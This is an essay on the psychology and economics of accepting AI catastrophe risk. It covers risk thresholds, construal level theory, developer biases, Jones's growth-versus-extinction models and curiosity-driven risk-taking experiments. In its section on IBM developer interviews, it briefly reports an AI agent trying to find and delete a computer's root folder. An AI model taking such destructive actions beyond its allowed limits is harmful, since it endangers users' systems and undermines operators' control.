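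People also find it hard to tell one small probability from another. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked people to judge the safety of a fictitious chemical plant that might release a deadly substance. Groups told that the odds of a death were 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million judged the plant about equally safe, even though the researchers had also given them the risk of dying in a car accident for comparison. Many people do not ask about the odds at all. In another experiment, on risky business decisions, only 22% of participants sought any information about probabilities.

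Ignoring a small risk can still be rational. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) point out in *Neglecting Disaster* that finding out how likely a loss is and what insurance costs takes time and effort. Suppose this would take a household $100 worth of effort, with a 1 in 10 chance of finding a policy worth $500 more to it than the price. The search is worth only $50 on average, so the household does better not to look. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that this effort alone can create a threshold below which people ignore a risk, even if they reason correctly.

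This defence works much better for a household than for an AI company or a government, because investigating a danger costs about the same however many people it threatens.

Thresholds also depend on how far ahead people look. A flood with a 1% chance each year may seem negligible to someone who thinks only about next year, but the chance of at least one such flood over 25 years is about 22%. In PreventionWeb's *Why your clients will buy insurance only after a disaster*, Kunreuther says that people who think only two or three years ahead see no payback from protective measures and dismiss extreme events as "below our threshold level of concern".

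A disaster can quickly push a risk above the threshold. In the 1930s, American insurers sold a policy that added cover for wind, riots, explosions and other hazards to standard fire insurance. Few people bought it, and some considered it a luxury. In 1938 a hurricane struck New England for the first time in a century, and many homeowners then wanted the policy. Many banks also began to require it for a mortgage, so changed attitudes were only part of the reason it spread.

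The threshold theory fits people who think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, but not everyone who carries on despite the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, a level few people would call negligible if it were the chance of their house burning down.

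### Psychological distance

Another explanation comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, happen to someone else, or may not happen at all. Someone invited to a wedding next year might think about love and celebration, but the day before, they are more likely to think about what to wear and how to get there. If the theory is right, people would think of a product launch next month in terms of customers and deadlines, but of an AI catastrophe only as a vague idea like "losing control".

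In an influential 1998 study, the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope tested the theory by asking people to choose between two descriptions of everyday actions. For example, "locking a door" could be described concretely as putting a key in the lock, or more abstractly as securing the house. People who imagined doing these things next year chose the abstract description more often than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

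Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the test in 78 laboratories, along with three tests of other kinds of distance, with 11,775 participants in total. The effect of time shrank to 0.08 standard deviations. On average, people who imagined the distant future chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for the near future. Distance in space and low likelihood made no clear difference. Social distance had the opposite effect from the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers adjusted for some of the abstract descriptions sounding more positive.

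In defence of the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticises the project for inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and presents a new study that did find an effect of time. These complaints may have some merit, but Calderon and colleagues got almost the same estimate for time after excluding everyone who had failed a comprehension question, and they saw no sign that the results depended on language. A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

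Construal level theory is therefore weak support for any claim about AI. In addition, Calderon's team tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Even if it does, someone who thinks about a catastrophe abstractly might take it just as seriously.

### Biases that developers might have

Developers have more to gain than most people from believing their AI systems are safe. Motivated reasoning means looking for reasons to believe what one already wants to believe. A person can do this sincerely, because they may examine only the unwelcome evidence closely.

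In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch lists several other biases that might lead developers to misjudge a dangerous system. He wrote the list in 2018, after many famous psychology experiments had failed to replicate, and chose effects that had held up well.

One reason is the illusion of control, in which people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. Critch cites a review of 53 experiments on it. Developers who have corrected every fault so far might assume they could also correct a system capable of resisting them. Another reason is optimism bias, in which people believe they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes such as cancer, divorce or a car accident. A company might accept that AI is dangerous in general but think its own system is an exception.

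Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it. Money and time already spent can't be recovered, so they are no reason to continue. Even so, a team that has spent two years on a design may be reluctant to drop it for a safer one. Of the items on the list, this one has the most directly relevant evidence, since Critch cites research from 2000 suggesting that software teams are particularly prone to it.

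Developers may also grow comfortable with a system simply because they see it every day. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and a review of 208 experiments found that repeated contact with something reliably makes people like it more. If developers also rely on the affect heuristic, they might assume that a system they like is safe. However, those experiments did not study decisions about releasing AI systems, so applying either effect to developers is an inference from other people and other tasks.

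### What the evidence on developers shows

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. All the developers had worked on reducing their product's risks. The researchers asked each one to rank five risks that applied to the product and explain the order.

The developers prioritized risks that could stop the agent working, drive away users or lead to regulatory violations. They gave less thought to wider harms, such as job losses. When they discussed safeguards, 22 of the 35 mentioned the extra engineering, 12 said safeguards could make the agent less useful, and nine had postponed them for lack of time. Lee's team describes the choice as one of "abstract benefits against tangible costs".

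One developer's agent had alarmed IBM's security staff by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all of a computer's files. The same developer gave low priority to the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because that belonged to a later stage of the product's schedule. Another said regulatory problems were "not really my concern". Fifteen developers described limits to their responsibility, often because another team had built the part that caused the risk.

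Uncertainty did not always make a risk seem less important. One developer ranked leaks of confidential data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Eleven developers also considered fines and other legal consequences, which can turn harm to others into a cost for the company.

The interviews are good evidence of the developers' priorities, but they do not show that the developers were biased. A perfectly rational employee with the same deadlines and the same boss might have ranked the risks the same way. All the participants worked at one company, which is not a leading developer of the most powerful models. They also discussed product faults rather than catastrophes.

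Field's survey of 111 AI experts comes closer to testing motivated reasoning. He asked how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

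Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but the influence could also run the other way, since someone who believes an off switch will work has a good reason to want AGI sooner. Knowledge may matter as well, because the least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. If financial interest were the main cause, people working in industry should have been more dismissive than academics. They were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but slightly less likely to trust the off switch (2.71 against 2.93). These small differences are weak evidence, because only about 18 respondents worked in industry and only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

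In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that for the owners of AI companies, "what's driving the research is short-term profits". He thinks researchers mostly follow their curiosity. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and so has seen the industry from inside, but he is giving his opinion. Even if he is right, the owners may not be making a mistake, because an owner who would receive most of the profit and suffer only a small part of the harm could weigh both accurately and still choose profit.

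### When it is right to discount a danger

Giving a speculative danger less weight can also be good judgement. A probability based on argument alone deserves less trust than one based on thousands of cases. If a terrible enough outcome could make up for any lack of evidence, whoever imagined the worst disaster could dictate policy. Many predicted disasters have also never happened. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not occur.

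*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for distrusting high estimates because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one starts from. People usually express probabilities as percentages, so a figure with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd to them, even if it is correct. But they are used to enormous numbers when they count the lives at stake. As a result, they may exaggerate both the probability of a remote disaster and the value of preventing it. The post suggests that AI safety work has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being effective.

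Anchoring may well inflate some estimates, but it cannot justify a figure that small. To be that sure safety work will fail, someone would have to understand future AI extremely well, and the main reason for discounting the danger was that nobody understands it that well.

How far someone should discount a risk depends on how much they doubt the argument for it. Suppose someone reads an argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%. They think the argument has only a 1 in 4 chance of being sound, and that the risk is 0.1% if it is not. Their own estimate should then be 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 5%, which is a quarter of the original figure but still a serious risk. Even if they thought there was no risk at all unless the argument was sound, they would have to give it a 1 in 200,000 chance of being sound to reach an estimate of one in a million.

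Past false alarms justify discounting new warnings somewhat, but they can't establish how much. Precautions may have prevented some of the predicted disasters. For human extinction, the record could contain only false alarms, since nobody would be left to record that a prediction had come true.

### Telling prudence from neglect

Two people may both dismiss a warning about AI, one after weighing the evidence and the other to avoid thinking about it. Researchers could tell them apart by their other behavior. The person who weighed the evidence should be willing to help fund research into the danger when the research costs little compared with the possible loss. That person should also be able to say beforehand what finding would change their mind, and then change it if that finding appears.

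Someone who discounts dangers because they are speculative should discount speculative benefits too. Many investors fund AI companies because they expect profits years from now from systems that do not exist yet. An investor who relies on forecasts of profit but rejects every forecast of harm as unproven applies an inconsistent standard of evidence.

The insurance research suggests a way to detect a threshold. A researcher could ask people how long a delay they would accept to remove each of five AI risks, and then to remove all five together. Someone who weighs probabilities should give an answer for all five that is close to the sum of the separate answers. Someone with a threshold might accept no delay for any single risk but a long one for the whole set.

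A regulator could look for present bias by asking companies to agree now to a safety test that takes effect in a year, then recording which ones ask to postpone it when the date arrives. A company might have a good reason to ask, such as new evidence that the test does not work, so the regulator would need to check the reason for each request.

Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by keeping the evidence the same and changing only people's stake in it. They could show developers a report of a fault in an AI system, telling a random half that their own company built it and the other half that a rival did. If the first group judged the fault less serious, self-interest or loyalty would be the likely cause. Engineers with no connection to either company could rate the same report, to show whether the developers had been too easy on their own system or too hard on their rival's.

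## Can it be rational to accept a risk of catastrophe for the sake of growth?

People accept a small chance of death for things they want, as when they drive to see a friend. A society might likewise accept some chance of an AI catastrophe because it expects AI to make everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; later version published in an economics journal, 2024), the economist Charles Jones worked out how large a chance could be worth taking.

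### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose consumption per person grows by 10% in each year that society runs an advanced AI, but each of those years also carries a 1% risk that the AI kills everyone. For comparison, the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Society has to choose how many years to run the AI.

Jones calls the growth rate g, the yearly risk δ and the number of years T. To keep the mathematics simple, he treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death has a utility of zero, society should choose the T that maximises:

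expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice.

Running AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It also puts everything people have, u(c), at risk at the rate δ. Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss, which gives the rule:

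u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

At a 1% risk, the first year of AI has an expected cost of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and a benefit of 10%, so it is worth starting. At a 2% risk, the expected cost is 12%, so society should never start.

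If society does start, people grow richer and each year of life becomes worth more to them. Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption (10% ÷ 1%). How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which doubling consumption always adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, then u(c) = 6 + ln c, and the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, when consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, over which the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

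This result is only a weak argument for accepting the risk. Expected utility is 6 without AI and about 6.70 after 40 years of it. Stopping after 20 years would give about 6.55 and reduce the risk of extinction from 33% to 18%. Even someone who accepts all of Jones's assumptions would therefore lose little by being much more cautious. Jones also says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up" to illustrate the trade-off.

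### Why the curvature of utility matters

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. When γ is 2, the utility function that fits Jones's figures is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption. That value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society then stops after about 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%. With a γ of 3, it stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

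This is because utility now has a ceiling. Life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Trading a certain 6 for a chance of 7 is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is at least 6/7, so nobody should accept a risk above about 14%, even for infinite consumption. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

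People with different incomes should also disagree about whether to take the risk. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, because 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person would want to start the AI and the average American would not. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones says that poorer countries might tolerate more risk for this reason. But the risk they took would also fall on people in richer countries.

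### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model allows for growth without AI and for medical advances. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Adopting AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking in each case.

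| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, the limit for infinite consumption is half the 14% calculated above, because people would have grown richer even without AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, similarly finds that allowing for growth from other sources weakens the case for taking large risks.

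Longer lives have a much larger effect than wealth once γ is 2 or more. The ceiling on utility does not limit the value of extra years of life, and a lower death rate offsets a risk of extinction. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year, and deaths account for half of that. At this rate, an endless future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of life today. Halving the death rate reduces the discount to 1.5% and makes the future worth about 67 years. That improvement alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

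If AI brings only wealth, greater concern for the future makes society more careful, and the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero. But if AI also halves mortality, Jones finds that a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%. In his example, the yearly discount is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much.

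These results depend heavily on assumptions about population. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster, and his measure of welfare counts every additional person. He replies that faster population growth is not essential, because a utilitarian who did not discount the future would still accept a risk of up to 50% if a fixed number of people were born each year and lived twice as long. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tried other assumptions about population growth and how society should value it. The acceptable risk ranged from 8% to 52%, compared with 30% in the original model.

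### Waiting and paying for safety

In Jones's models, society either uses AI or does not. He acknowledges that a third option, delaying while safety research reduces the risk, may be best.

His numbers can be used to calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring infinite consumption at a 5% risk of extinction, and society could postpone it for five years. If AI would not affect the death rate, waiting is worthwhile when it brings the risk below about 4.1%. If AI would also halve the death rate, people would die during the delay whom AI would have saved, so the risk would have to fall below about 1.8%. The case for a pause therefore depends on how much safer the pause would make AI, which nobody has measured.

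In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and considers how much to spend on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP while responding to a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

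Money spent on safety might not work, however. In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and no amount of spending could remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Spending anything is worthwhile only if:

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake > 1

Here effectiveness, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, is 0.5. The period is 10 years, and the lives that spending could save are worth 60% of a year's GDP, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

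Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, reports that 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate of how effectively safety spending reduces the risk. Jones let effectiveness vary from 0 to 99% because there are no data on it. His result still implies that anyone who thinks the risk is at least 1% and that safety research works moderately well should support far more spending on it, whether or not they want AI development to stop.

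### Individual death and extinction

In Jones's growth models, a certainty that 10% of people will die is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone will, because each person faces the same 10% chance of death in both cases. Jones admits that many people consider extinction worse, and that their view could justify accepting less risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give one reason to treat the risk of individual death differently from the risk of human extinction. A person who cares about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but children don't protect against extinction. Suppose m is the yearly risk of individual death and M the yearly risk of extinction. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of each successive year by (1 − M) × (1 − m), while the head of a family whose births exactly replace its deaths multiplies it only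 by 1 − M. If both risks are 1%, these factors are about 0.98 and 0.99.

This weakens Jones's result on longer lives. If births fell so that the population stayed constant, halving the death rate would not change how such a family values the future, and the largest acceptable risk would return to a few per cent. But the family's point of view is incomplete too, because few people would consider a new baby full compensation for their own death.

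Growiec and Prettner also describe a paradox in which people who come to believe that extinction is likely have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. They make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk, but that covers nearly every safety measure anyone would fund. The paradox is more convincing when there are several dangers, because preventing one disaster is worth less if another will probably follow.

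Jones deliberately leaves future generations out of his spending calculation to show that people who care only about themselves should pay a lot for safety. When he counts one future generation, the same size as the present population, the best amount to spend rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They warn that a democratic government could not base its policy on giving full weight to all future people, because this could require extreme sacrifices from those alive now.

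### What a life is worth, and who decides

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should accept far less risk than Jones's figures suggest. With a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after AI takes over, they put the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction at 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 45%.

Much of the gap comes from how they value life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which their utility function gives life no value. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. Using Jones's figure and keeping everything else the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on both ordinary risk aversion and a value of life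 far above the one that American regulators use.

The regulators' figure may not apply to large risks, because it comes mostly from how people deal with small risks to themselves, such as the extra pay they want for a dangerous job. Someone who would accept $10,000 for a 1-in-1,000 risk of death would not necessarily accept $5 million for a 50% risk. Estimates of γ have a similar problem, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people's attitudes to money may not reveal how much extinction risk they would accept.

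Both models also assume a benevolent planner who chooses for everyone. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide instead, and that they may be unusually willing to take risks. Jones has the same concern about entrepreneurs. A gamble that is rational for a founder with a γ of 1 could be bad for most of the people exposed to it, even if everyone agrees on the odds.

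### When nobody knows the odds

Jones's rule needs a value for δ, and nobody has a reliable one. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from under 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Yudkowsky).

One way to handle uncertainty about the risk is to average over the possibilities. Someone with logarithmic utility who thinks yearly risks of 1% and 2% are equally likely should run the AI in Jones's model for about seven and a half years. They should run it for 40 years if they know the risk is 1%, and not at all if they know it is 2%. But when estimates differ as widely as LeCun's and Yudkowsky's, the average depends mostly on how much weight one gives to each.

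The American economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued in 2009 that this kind of ignorance could overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. When there is little evidence about extreme outcomes, their probability may fall only slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose losses of 10, 100 and 1,000 have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. They add 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to the expected loss, and still larger losses would hardly matter. If the probabilities are instead 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, each loss adds 0.1. If this pattern continues, the expected loss grows without limit as worse outcomes are included, and society should be willing to give up almost anything to avoid the danger.

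Jones regards AI, like climate change, as a fat-tailed risk, according to a summary of one of his talks (Markus Academy, 2023). But Weitzman's conclusion does not apply to Jones's model, because the expected loss can be infinite only if the possible losses have no limit, and Jones treats extinction as a finite loss of utility. Anyone who thinks extinction would be infinitely bad can reject that assumption, but they would then have to oppose every activity that made extinction even slightly more likely, whatever its benefits.

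Another response to unknown odds is the precautionary principle. Under its moderate form, scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm is no reason to delay measures against it. A stricter version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has appealed to precaution because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is and humanity could not recover from the worst ones.

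Sunstein objects that the strict version forbids too much, since holding back a technology can also cause serious harm. If AI could cure cancer, banning it would cause deaths, so the principle would seem to prohibit both using AI and banning it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this is reasonable when there are no reliable probabilities, the other options could realistically lead to an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about gaining more than the safe option gives them.

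The dispute over whether powerful AI meets that last condition is the same as the dispute over γ. People in rich countries who live comfortably might care little about becoming ten times richer. This is less plausible for people in poverty, or for a patient with a disease that AI might cure.

Accepting a risk of catastrophe therefore does not by itself prove that someone is irrational. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of several leading AI companies have put the risk at around 10–25% and continued to develop AI. In Jones's model, even infinite economic growth could not justify a 20% risk for someone with a γ of 2. They could justify it if they expected AI to halve the death rate, or if their γ were close to 1. A developer might also believe that a rival would build the same system anyway, so stopping would not remove the risk. Developers who accept such odds should be able to say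 which of these reasons they are relying on.

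## How does curiosity lead people to take risks they understand?

People sometimes take a known risk just to find something out, even when they don't expect it to bring them money or a longer life. An AI researcher may want to know what a larger system could do, and a customer may want to see it at work. Psychologists have studied how strong this motive is by offering people trivial information at the risk of an electric shock.

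### The information gap

In 1994, the American economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity comes from an information gap, which a person feels between what they know and what they want to know. He thought it worked rather like hunger, in that the person feels deprived and wants the feeling to stop. People have to notice the gap before they can feel it, so nobody wonders how a magic trick works until they have seen or heard about it.

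Loewenstein expected curiosity to grow as a person came closer to a complete answer. Someone who knows the capitals of 3 of the 50 American states probably thinks of herself as knowing three. Someone who knows 47 is more likely to think about the three she is missing, and to want to learn them. Later research has not settled whether he was right. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews experiments with conflicting results. Some found the most curiosity in people who were close to an answer, some in people who knew a moderate amount, and some in people who knew very little.

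There is better evidence that people grow more curious as an outcome becomes harder to predict. Van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021), in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, showed 34 people a series of vases, each containing 20 red and blue marbles. Each colour stood for a sum between 10 and 90 cents, which the participant would gain (or in some rounds lose) if the computer drew that colour. The researchers measured the uncertainty of each lottery by its variance:

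uncertainty = Σ probability(outcome) × (outcome − average outcome)²

Suppose a red marble is worth 90 cents and a blue one 10 cents. With ten of each, the average outcome is 50 cents and the uncertainty is ½ × 40² + ½ × 40² = 1,600. With 18 red marbles and 2 blue ones, the average is 82 cents and the uncertainty is 0.9 × 8² + 0.1 × 72² = 576. Participants were more curious about lotteries with greater uncertainty, whether they stood to gain or lose, even though they could not influence the draw.

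A separate group of 34 people rated how happy they were that each lottery would be played, and were slightly less happy about the more uncertain ones. This fits Loewenstein's view that curiosity is unpleasant, but it may only mean that people prefer safer bets. In half the rounds, participants knew they would never see the result. If unsatisfied curiosity had been bothering them, uncertainty should have lowered their happiness more in those rounds than in the others, but it did not.

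### Information as a reward

Many psychologists now think people value information for its own sake, as they value food or money. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe two studies of a card game in which players paid to see the cards early, even though looking could not change what they won. Monkeys and crows also give up part of a reward to learn sooner what they will get. People will wait for the answers to trivia questions, and they wait longer when they are more curious.

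None of this is necessarily irrational. Under expected utility theory, people can value whatever they like, so paying to learn a useless fact may be no stranger than paying to see a film. Paying for information that makes one feel worse is harder to defend. In another set of experiments, people played a game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen, but lost it if the balloon burst. Afterwards they could find out how much more they might have won. Participants spent effort, time and money to learn this, although they had no further use for the information and it made them feel worse.

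FitzGibbon's team explain this with a distinction from addiction research between wanting something and liking it. A drug user may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. The team suggest that a puzzle or a closed box can produce a similar urge for information, which is strongest when the information is available at once. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found some support for this. People were more willing to seek out unwelcome information, such as what others were saying about them, when they could have it immediately. This looks much like present bias, but few experiments have compared immediate and delayed information.

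### The Pandora effect

In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) ran four experiments to test whether people would expose themselves to something unpleasant just to resolve an uncertainty. They named the effect after the woman in Greek myth who opened a box despite a warning and released the evils of the world.

In one experiment, 54 students waited in a room for the real task to begin. The researchers told them they could pass the time by clicking ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study. For half the students, red stickers marked the five pens that gave an electric shock and green stickers marked the five that did not. For the other half, all ten pens had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some contained batteries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students with yellow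 pens clicked about five of them, while students who could tell the pens apart clicked about three, one green and two red.

The two groups differed less in shocks than in clicks. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half the pens were live, so five clicks on yellow pens would give about two and a half shocks. The other group took about two shocks on purpose, perhaps because they were curious what a shock felt like.

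A student who wanted to try one live pen and one dead one would need more clicks if all the pens looked the same. To rule out this explanation, Hsee and Ruan gave every student in their next experiment ten pens of each colour, so anyone who wanted to compare the two kinds could click just one red and one green. According to Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, students clicked 42% of the yellow pens (about four) and 14% of the others (between one and two of each colour).

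The remaining experiments replaced the shocks with unpleasant sounds and pictures. In one, students saw 48 buttons on a screen. A button marked "nails" played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, one marked "water" played running water, and one marked "?" was equally likely to play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while those who saw mostly labelled buttons clicked about 28. The first group also reported being less happy afterwards.

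In the last experiment, online participants could click to reveal obscured pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and silverfish. Again, people clicked more when they did not know what they would see. But when they had to predict how they would feel about their choice before making it, they clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier overall. It seems that people could foresee their displeasure but often did not think about it unless asked. The question may also have worked partly by slowing them down.

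### Taking the risk with the odds in view

The students with yellow pens did not know how many were live, so they may have misjudged the risk. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (2020), Lau, Ozono and colleagues showed people the odds before every choice.

In the first experiment, 32 people watched short videos of magic tricks and rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were to see the secret. After each video, a wheel of fortune showed their chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6, and they could accept or refuse. If they accepted and won, they earned a token that might let them see how the trick worked. If they lost, they got a token that might lengthen an electric shock at the end of the session. They had already felt shocks of increasing strength, up to a level that was uncomfortable but not painful, and they wore electrodes throughout.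 In other rounds, the prize was food, and nobody had eaten for at least two hours.

People refused more gambles as the chance of a shock rose. But at any given chance of a shock, they accepted more often when they were more curious about the magic trick. Hunger had a similar effect on gambles for food. The same rise in the rating multiplied the odds of accepting by about 3.2 for magic tricks and 3.1 for food.

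Lau and colleagues repeated the experiment with 61 people in brain scanners, half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Curiosity again made people more likely to accept a gamble, though hunger had a stronger effect. When people accepted a gamble for either prize, the striatum, a part of the brain that responds to rewards, was more active. The striatum has other functions too, so the scans are only suggestive. The researchers excluded two other volunteers who had accepted every gamble, because they had no refusals to compare.

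To test whether curious people accepted the gamble because they felt lucky, Lau's team asked another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning in each round before they decided. The more curious people were, the more often they accepted, but there was no evidence that curiosity changed their estimates, which stayed close to the odds on the wheel. In the rounds with magic tricks, the estimates were about 175 times as probable under a statistical model without curiosity as under one that included it.

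A simple calculation shows what may be happening. Let *v* be the value to someone of learning the secret, *s* the unpleasantness of the shock and *p* the chance of winning. They should accept if:

p × v > (1 − p) × s

At even odds, the gamble is worth taking if people value the secret more than they dislike the shock. When the chance of a shock is 5 in 6, they have to value the secret more than five times as much as they dislike the shock. Curiosity raises the value they place on the secret, *v*, without changing the probability, *p*.

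If this is right, informing people about a danger will restrain their curiosity only if their beliefs about it were wrong. For example, someone who thought the chance of a shock was 1 in 2 and learns that it is 2 in 3 will refuse unless they value the secret at least twice as much as they dislike the shock. The mildly curious will drop out, but the most curious will carry on, and they may be the people who matter when anyone can develop a technology.

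But Lau's wheel displayed the odds as coloured slices, which left little room for wishful thinking, whereas nobody can see the odds of an AI catastrophe. A researcher who finds a project fascinating may also come to think it is safe, as the affect heuristic would predict. Curiosity could then distort the researcher's estimate of the risk as well as raise the reward for taking it.

### Boredom, thrills and trust

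People may also accept shocks for reasons that have little to do with curiosity. In a study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, 55 students sat alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button to give themselves an electric shock. They had already felt the shock, and three-quarters had said they would pay to avoid it. Even so, 25 students pressed the button, and one did so 190 times. Wilson concluded that people find it hard to entertain themselves with their own thoughts and will accept some pain as a distraction.

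Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, repeated this study with more buttons, which gave the familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. People who only wanted a distraction should have preferred the weakest shock, and people drawn to uncertainty the random one. Of the 70 participants in the first experiment, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every button.

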